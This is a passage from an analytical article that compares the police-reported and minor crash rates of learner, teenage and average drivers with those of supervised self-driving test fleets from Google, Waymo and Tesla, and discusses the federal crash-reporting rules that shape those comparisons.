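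Learners had 79 contacts per million miles, compared with only 19 for the adults in Simons-Morton and colleagues' study, which seems at odds with the finding that learners are as safe as adults. Perhaps most of the learners' nine contacts were bumps at parking speed, which would raise their crash count without much affecting how often they came close to a serious crash. Until someone records many more learners, it is reasonable to conclude that they get into dangerous situations no more often than adults, but doubtful that the same is true of scrapes.

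The crashes were also very unevenly spread. Of the 82 teenagers driving alone, 54 had no crashes, while 11 had 32 of the 49 crashes. An average teenage crash rate therefore combines a small group of dangerous drivers with a large group of fairly safe ones, unlike the average for a fleet running one version of the software.

### Why the rate jumps

Passing the test doesn't make anyone a worse driver, so something else must change when the supervisor leaves. Gershon told Rapaport that having parents in the car "makes all the difference", because they keep teenagers focused and help them avoid dangerous situations. Licensed teenagers also drove more safely with a parent as a passenger. According to the National Safety Council's *Teen Drivers*, having an adult aged 35 to 64 in the car halves the risk that a driver of 16 or 17 will die in a crash.

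Part of the eightfold increase comes from the teenagers themselves, who brake, accelerate and turn harder when nobody is watching. A prototype car wouldn't drive more recklessly without its safety driver. Its crash rate would rise only because nobody was correcting its errors, so the increase in the teenagers' crash rate is a poor guide to how much the car's would rise.

Another explanation is that learners drive in easier conditions, but the recorded differences are small or in the opposite direction. The National Academies' *Outcomes of Variability in Teen Driving Experience and Exposure* (2025) reanalysed the Virginia recordings and found that learners did about 10% of their practice at night, more than 80% on slower roads, and almost 90% of their trips on familiar routes. New drivers in a second group, recorded only after they were licensed, did about 12% of their driving at night and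 9% on fast roads, half the learners' share. In the Virginia group, unfamiliar routes made up a larger share of trips with a permit than in the first months of driving alone.

Driving more at night could not explain the jump either. The Silver Lining's *beginning teen drivers guide*, an older brochure on an insurer's website, puts the fatal crash rate of 16- to 19-year-olds at about four times as high per mile at night as by day. At that ratio, a teenager who went from driving 10% of miles at night to 25% would have a fatal crash rate about a third higher. Road type and darkness therefore matter, but their effects are small beside an eightfold increase, and the loss of the supervisor probably accounts for most of it.

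### What graduated licensing does

Graduated licensing lets teenagers gain experience while limiting their exposure to the most dangerous kinds of driving. New Zealand introduced it in 1987, Florida became the first US state to adopt it in 1996, and every state now has some version. A teenager first drives under supervision, then passes a road test and receives an intermediate licence that restricts night driving and young passengers, and finally gets a full licence.

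The restrictions target the situations in which teenagers are most likely to die. In 2024, 35% of teenage crash deaths happened between 9 p.m. and 3 a.m. The National Safety Council reports that drivers aged 16 or 17 have twice the risk of dying in a crash with one passenger as when driving alone, and seven times the risk with a mixture of teenage and young adult passengers. Weast lists the current best practice as a permit at 16, at least 70 hours of supervised practice, a licence at 17, and bans on teenage passengers and on night driving from 8 p.m.

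Between 1996 and 2024, the number of drivers in fatal crashes per capita fell by 58% among 16- to 19-year-olds and by 26% among 35- to 69-year-olds. Graduated licensing probably explains part of that difference, though teenagers may also drive less than they used to. Studies comparing states give more direct evidence. Weast cites one that associates raising the licensing age from 16 to 17 with a 13% lower fatal crash rate among 15- to 17-year-olds.

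*Licensing Examination and Crash Outcomes Postlicensure in Young Drivers* suggests that age alone does not make new drivers safe. In Ohio, where applicants under 18 must take driver training and follow graduated licensing, people licensed at 18 crashed more in their first year than those licensed at 16 or 17. The researchers had no mileage data, so the 18-year-olds may simply have driven more.

How learners practise seems to matter too. Virginia requires 45 hours of practice, but the less experienced half of the filmed group averaged only 17 recorded hours. Ehsani and colleagues found no clear link between the miles a learner drove and later crashes. Teenagers who practised regularly crashed less, and so did those who made more car-handling errors in their first ten hours. These findings are tentative because the study had only 82 people. They fit the idea that learners benefit from making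 mistakes while someone is there to prevent a crash.

Published crash rates for teenagers already reflect these restrictions. In many states, teenagers covered by them are not allowed to carry friends or drive late at night, so their crash rates are a somewhat strict benchmark for a company whose test cars drive through city centres at midnight.

### Three benchmarks in one unit

Police-reported crashes per million miles are the best common unit, because reliable figures exist for most drivers and companies have some idea of which of their crashes would qualify. The average driver has 3.7 of these crashes per million miles, and drivers aged 16 and 17 have 14.3. The teenage figure includes some learners, so the rate for teenagers driving alone is probably a little higher.

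The learners in the Virginia study drove too few miles to measure their rate of police-reported crashes directly. The 90 learners drove about 113,000 miles in total. Over that distance, they would have had 0.4 police-reported crashes at the rate for adults aged 30 to 59 and 1.6 at the rate for drivers aged 16 and 17. But their rate of crashes and near-crashes was about the same as that of adults in the same cars, so the police-reported rate for ages 30 to 59, 3.2 crashes per million miles, is a reasonable estimate for learners.

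On these figures, the student-driver standard is about 4.5 times as strict as the teenage-driver standard. If police-reported crashes rise as steeply as crashes and near-crashes do, teenagers in their first three months would have about 26 police-reported crashes per million miles, and the student-driver standard would be eight times as strict as that. The student-driver standard is also slightly stricter than the average-driver standard, because the parents who supervise learners are among the safer drivers. Templeton's aim of doing decently better than the ordinary driver is therefore close to the level of safety in a good driving lesson.

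Drivers aged 16 and 17 crash often enough that a self-driving car might do no worse without a safety driver. Google's 13 simulated contacts in 2015 come to about 31 per million miles, well under the 83 per million for those drivers, although Google's figure excludes any real collisions its cars had.

The last column of the table gives the crash-free miles needed to beat each benchmark with 95% confidence.

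| Benchmark | Police-reported crashes per million miles | Average miles between crashes | Crash-free miles needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner with a supervising adult (estimate) | 3.2 | 310,000 | 940,000 |
| Driver aged 16 or 17 | 14.3 | 70,000 | 210,000 |
| Average driver | 3.7 | 270,000 | 800,000 |

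## The crash record of test cars with safety drivers

In 2019 Waymo's test cars drove 6.1 million miles around Phoenix with a safety driver at the wheel and had 19 contacts, from light touches to crashes that set off airbags. Tesla's robotaxis in Austin, with a safety monitor aboard, had 14 reported crashes in roughly their first 800,000 miles. Tesla's rate per mile was five to six times Waymo's, and the real gap is probably wider, because Waymo counted every touch while Tesla had to report only crashes that met a federal threshold.

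It is harder to compare either fleet with learners or teenagers, because most human crash rates come from police reports.

### Why companies report bumps that drivers do not

Drivers usually don't report minor crashes, such as backing into a post at 2 mph. The Virginia Tech Transportation Institute (2016) cites estimates that between 15% and 60% of crashes go unreported. A test car's sensors record even minor contact, and the company often must report it by law. When the institute did its research, California required companies to report every crash involving a self-driving car, however minor.

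The main federal rule is an order that NHTSA first issued in 2021 to a list of named companies. Under the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a crash can count if the self-driving system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it, so a company can't leave out a collision because the safety driver took over at the last moment. The order also covers crashes where the test car hit nothing but may have contributed, for example by braking so suddenly that one car behind it ran into another.

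Companies must report a crash within five days if somebody dies or goes to hospital, an airbag inflates, a vehicle needs towing, or any vehicle involved hits a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. They must report other crashes by the middle of the following month if the damage probably exceeds $1,000. Below that amount, they have to report a crash only if the test car struck something or was the only vehicle involved.

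This version took effect on 16 June 2025. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the earlier deadline for serious crashes was one day. The new version also added a damage threshold, so a light tap from behind, which used to count, now usually doesn't. A fleet that drives as it did before will therefore report slightly fewer crashes. It still covers the most informative minor crashes, those in which the test car hit something.

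NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* doesn't require companies to report how far their vehicles drive, which is needed to calculate a crash rate, and the agency urges caution in comparing companies' crash counts. Companies may also ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the software version, whether the car was within its intended operating conditions, and the written account of the crash. Without the written account, outsiders can seldom tell who was at fault.

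Test fleets therefore need to be compared with two sets of human crash rates. For a company that counts every contact, the best match is the camera study by Simons-Morton and colleagues, which found 19 contacts per million miles for drivers aged 35 to 55 and 83 for those aged 16 and 17. For more serious crashes, police-reported rates are a better match, which are an estimated 3.2 per million miles for supervised learners, 3.7 for the average driver and 14.3 for drivers aged 16 and 17. The 95% ranges given below for test fleets allow only for chance.

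### Google's cars up to 2015

Google commissioned the Virginia Tech institute to find out whether its cars crashed more often than human drivers. The resulting report, *Automated Vehicle Crash Rate Comparison Using Naturalistic Data* (2016), covers about 1.3 million miles. Google's cars had 8.7 crashes per million miles, but that figure includes even minor bumps, so it isn't directly comparable to the national rate of 1.9, which counts only crashes reported to police.

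To make the comparison fairer, the researchers sorted Google's crashes by severity, using a scale from a study that had filmed ordinary drivers over more than 34 million miles:

- Level 1 covers crashes with an injury, an airbag deployment, a rollover, a tow or a very sharp change in speed.
- Level 2 covers lesser crashes that a driver would be expected to report, with at least $1,500 of damage.
- Level 3 covers contact with minimal damage, and most cases of leaving the road.
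- Level 4 covers low-risk scrapes, such as clipping a kerb in a tight turn, which the researchers left out.

Google's rate fell to 3.2 crashes per million miles when only Level 1 and 2 crashes were counted. The researchers then raised the national rate to 4.2 to allow for unreported crashes, which made it higher than Google's.

The adjustment is reasonable, but it leaves few crashes. A rate of 3.2 per million miles over 1.3 million miles is about four crashes, so the true rate could be anywhere from 0.8 to 7.9. That range includes the rates for the learner and the average driver, but not the rate for drivers aged 16 and 17. The Virginia Tech Transportation Institute considered the data too uncertain to conclude with strong confidence that Google's cars had fewer serious crashes. Its comparison may slightly favor human drivers, because the national rate, like Templeton's, probably counts a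 two-car collision only once.

The evidence on minor crashes is better. Google's cars had about 11 crashes in total, which gives a range of 4.2 to 15 per million miles. The top of that range is still below the 19 contacts per million miles that cameras recorded for middle-aged drivers. The institute also found that Google's cars had lower crash rates than the drivers it filmed at every level of severity.

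The researchers judged that none of Google's cars was at fault while driving itself. They assigned fault by the same method as the study of filmed drivers, although Google paid for the work and supplied the records. A more important limitation is that the crash rate covers only cars in self-driving mode, so it may leave out crashes just after a takeover, like the one in Mountain View in 2018.

### Waymo's cars in Phoenix

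Schwall and colleagues avoided this problem for Waymo's 2019 fleet by including real collisions that followed a takeover. The fleet had 20 real contacts, including two that the paper classes as simulated. One happened in a car with nobody at the wheel, which leaves 19 with a safety driver aboard.

Waymo's rate is 3.1 contacts per million miles, with a range of 1.9 to 4.9. That is about a sixth of the rate for middle-aged drivers in the camera study and about a twenty-seventh of the rate for drivers aged 16 and 17. Waymo's count is also stricter because it includes touches too light for the camera study to register.

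To compare the 19 contacts with police-reported crashes, we need to know how many were serious. Three had at least a 10% chance of causing a minor injury. The paper gives only the simulated severity of the two reclassified collisions, so the total could be as high as five. Three to five crashes is 0.5 to 0.8 per million miles, and allowing for chance, the true rate could be as high as 1.9. Police may also have heard about some of the gentler contacts, but even if they had heard about all 19, the rate would have been 3.1, about the same as a supervised learner's and below the average driver's.

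This is the best available record of supervised driving, but it is weak evidence about immature software, because in 2019 some of Waymo's cars in the same area were already carrying passengers with nobody at the wheel. The roads had speed limits of 45 mph or less. Waymo's safety drivers also had good driving records and defensive-driving training, and the company monitored them continually for drowsiness. Waymo expects such people to avoid collisions better than ordinary drivers, because they don't have to steer or navigate and can concentrate on what might go wrong. The Volvo experiments give reason to doubt that this holds for everyone who supervises a car, but it seems to have held well enough in Phoenix.

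### Tesla's monitored robotaxis in Austin

Tesla's service has been running since June 2025, so nearly all its crash reports fall under the narrower federal rule. Outsiders have worked out its crash rate by dividing the number of reports by Tesla's occasional statements about mileage:

| Period | Reported crashes | Estimated miles | Miles per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch to October 2025 | 4 | 250,000 | 62,500 |
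| Launch to November 2025 | 9 | 500,000 | 55,000 |
| Launch to mid-January 2026 | 14 | 800,000 | 57,000 |

The first row comes from Electrek, an electric vehicle news site, and the second from Jacobs' *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows*. Dagens' *Tesla robotaxis crashing far more often than human drivers* reports Electrek's later estimate, which extends Tesla's published mileage to mid-January. The last row works out to 17.5 crashes per million miles, with a range of 9.6 to 29.

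The estimate may overstate the crash rate because the 800,000 miles are paid miles, according to Fortune (2026). Some of the crashes happened with no passenger aboard, so the estimate includes crashes on unpaid trips but leaves out the miles driven on them. Nobody outside Tesla knows how many unpaid miles there were.

Most of the crashes happened at low speed. The nine that Jacobs describes include two collisions with stationary objects and others with two SUVs, a cyclist and an animal. In the next five, one Tesla hit a fixed object at 17 mph, two reversed into objects at 1 and 2 mph, one was in a collision with a truck at 4 mph, and one was in a collision with a bus while standing still. CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas* reports two crashes with minor injuries. Tesla first reported one of these as property damage only, then changed the report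 five months later to an injury that needed hospital treatment.

For most of this period, Tesla asked NHTSA to withhold the written accounts as confidential business information, so outsiders could not judge fault in most cases. NHTSA published the accounts in May 2026, and Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* describes them. Robotaxis had clipped the mirrors of two other vehicles, and one had hit a dog that ran into the street. In two crashes, a remote operator was driving. In July 2025, a safety monitor asked for help, and the remote operator sped up, mounted the kerb and hit a metal fence. In January 2026, another remote operator drove into a construction barricade at about 9 mph.

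Both remote-driving crashes happened after a human took control, so they count as crashes caused by takeovers. A safety monitor was in the car each time but did not prevent the collision. A monitor who has just handed over to a colleague may well assume that the colleague can see obstacles such as a fence.

In the newsletter *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, which is critical of Tesla, Motorhead (2026) finds it suspicious that the company reported its remote-driving crashes as happening with the self-driving system engaged. The 30-second rule may explain this, since the order covers a crash if the software was on shortly beforehand, regardless of who was steering at the end.

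Tesla began removing monitors on 22 January 2026. Motorhead counts 43 robotaxi crashes in the federal data by the end of September, 19 with a monitor aboard and 24 without. The monitored mileage over the same period is much less certain. Basenor's *Tesla Robotaxi Miles* (2026), a vendor's blog post, reports 2.4 million paid miles by the end of June, of which Tesla says about 380,000 were unsupervised. That leaves about two million monitored miles. With 19 crashes, the rate is about 9.4 per million miles, roughly half the earlier estimate.

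Part of this drop could be real improvement. But the mileage total may include rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, which would add miles to the calculation without necessarily adding the crashes from those rides. Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* reports that a safety monitor still rides in every car there. Tesla's December 2026 claim of more than ten million autonomous miles doesn't help, because, as UA.News' *Tesla robotaxis surpass 10 million autonomous miles* notes, the company did not say whether these include supervised rides. The estimate up to mid-January is therefore the better one to use.

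### Tesla's case and its critics'

Tesla's public claims concern the cars without monitors. In July 2026 the company told investors that these cars had driven more than 380,000 miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). Tesla must not count some crashes as notable, because Motorhead found about three a month in driverless cars from May.

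Tesla has since published a fuller safety report, which Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* summarises. It covers 3.1 million driverless miles up to 18 October. Tesla claims that in those miles no airbags deployed, no pedestrians or cyclists were struck, and nobody was injured in a collision where the robotaxi made first contact. That last claim excludes a crash in which another vehicle knocked an SUV into a stationary robotaxi, sending someone to hospital. It is fair to say the robotaxi did not cause that injury. But the report starts on the day Tesla began removing monitors, so it leaves out the supervised testing.

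Critics have focused on the miles driven with safety monitors. Jacobs contrasts Tesla's rate of one crash every 55,000 miles with human drivers' rate of one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles, a ninefold difference. This compares low-speed scrapes with crashes serious enough to be reported to the police, the mistake Google's study was meant to correct. Electrek used Tesla's own figure for the average American, one minor crash every 229,000 miles, which makes the robotaxis' crash rate four times as high. This comparison is fairer, but it still depends on what Tesla counts as a minor crash.

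The result is very different with the camera study as the baseline. Its middle-aged drivers hit something about once every 53,000 miles, almost the same as Tesla's one crash per 57,000. This comparison makes Tesla look better than it should, because the cameras catch bumps too small for the federal reports. Still, depending on the baseline, the robotaxis' record in Austin could be anywhere from about as good as a middle-aged driver's to several times worse.

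The comparison also depends on how many of the 14 crashes a human driver would have reported to the police. If three, Tesla's monitored cars crash as often as the average driver, and if 11, nearly as often as drivers aged 16 and 17. Three seems too few, given two injuries and collisions involving a cyclist, a bus and a truck, but 11 seems too many, given the low speeds. Six would give a rate of 7.5 per million miles, about twice the average driver's, with a range of 2.8 to 16. Two injury crashes in 800,000 miles is also more than twice the rate for drivers aged 30 to 59, but two events could easily be bad luck.

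Electrek's better argument is that the cars had this record even with a safety monitor aboard. Nobody has published how often the monitors prevented a crash, so the software alone may have crashed much more often than these figures suggest.

Electrek also compares Tesla with Waymo, whose driverless cars had a reported crash about every 98,600 miles. Waymo's total includes years when companies had to report small bumps that Tesla may now leave out, so Waymo's lead would probably be larger under the same rules.

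### Crashes that a safety driver cannot prevent

Templeton expects a car with a safety driver to have almost no crashes, since two drivers would have to fail at once. Waymo's record shows that not every crash requires both to fail. Someone else's mistake led to at least 17 of the 19 contacts involving its supervised cars. In 13, another vehicle ran into the back of the Waymo car, ten times at a relative speed below 6 mph. One of the other three vehicles was travelling more than 20 mph over the speed limit.

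Test cars might also invite such collisions by braking unexpectedly. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that in three contacts with pedestrians or cyclists, two of them simulated, the car had stopped in a way the other person may not have expected. But there is no clear sign that Waymo's cars were hit from behind unusually often. On city streets with limits up to 45 mph, about 34% of police-reported crashes are rear-end collisions. At the national rate of 1.9 crashes per million miles, a driver is hit from behind about 0.65 times per million miles, or about 1.6 times if 60% of these crashes go unreported. Waymo's 13 such collisions come to 2.1 per million miles, with a range of 1.1 to 3.6, and include touches that did no damage.

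Templeton's expectation holds up much better for crashes in which the test car runs into something. Waymo's cars hit no fixed objects in 6.1 million miles, even in the replays that left out the safety driver's corrections. Tesla's cars drove about an eighth of that distance, and at least five of their first 14 crashes were with stationary objects. Those crashes were mostly gentle, and a monitor in the passenger seat probably has a poor view behind a reversing car. But a safety driver with a mirror and a brake pedal should hardly ever let a car back into a fixed post.

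The comparison with novices should still include crashes that other people cause, but a company checking whether its safety drivers are doing their job should separately count the crashes in which its car hit something.

### Each fleet against the benchmarks

The table compares each fleet's police-reported rate, or the closest estimate of it, with the three benchmarks.

| Fleet | Crashes per million miles (range) | Supervised learner (3.2) | Driver aged 16 or 17 (14.3) | Average driver (3.7) |
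|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, up to 2015 | 3.2 (0.8–7.9) | Not known | Better | Not known |
| Uber, 2018 | About 11 (no range) | Probably worse | Not known | Probably worse |
| Waymo in Phoenix, 2019 | 0.5–0.8 (0.1–1.9) | Probably better | Better | Probably better |
| Tesla in Austin, to mid-January 2026 | About 7.5 (2.8–16) | Not known, perhaps worse | Probably better | Not known, perhaps worse |

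Uber's figure is a rough conversion of Robbie Miller's figure of one contact every 15,000 miles, using the human drivers' ratio of about six contacts per police-reported crash. Tesla's figure assumes that six of its 14 crashes were serious enough to report. Its rate could be close to the average driver's if its monitored mileage was larger than estimated.

Of the companies in the table, only Waymo has good evidence that its cars met the student-driver standard during testing, and that evidence depends on using its injury-risk classes in place of police reports. Google's cars may well have met the standard too, but 1.3 million miles was too few to show it.

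Tesla also tests its Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi, with a test driver aboard. According to UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight crashes in the US in two months*, these cars had four crashes in September 2026, two with minor injuries and one at 53 mph on a Philadelphia highway. Tesla withheld the written accounts and has not given the mileage, so a crash rate can't be calculated. It also filed the crashes under Level 2 driver assistance, where companies have to report only crashes with a death, a hospital visit, an airbag deployment or a pedestrian or cyclist struck. The federal data may therefore leave out any smaller collisions. The Level 2 category looks doubtful for a car designed to have no steering wheel, because the federal reporting order treats a prototype as a self-driving system if its maker intends it to become one.

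Federal crash reports are not enough to calculate crash rates for other fleets either. Zoox files these reports, and the order also names the American branches of Chinese developers, including Pony.ai and Apollo, Baidu's self-driving business. To calculate a rate for any of them, or for Waymo's current testing, an outsider would also need the number of miles driven with a safety driver aboard, separate from driverless miles.
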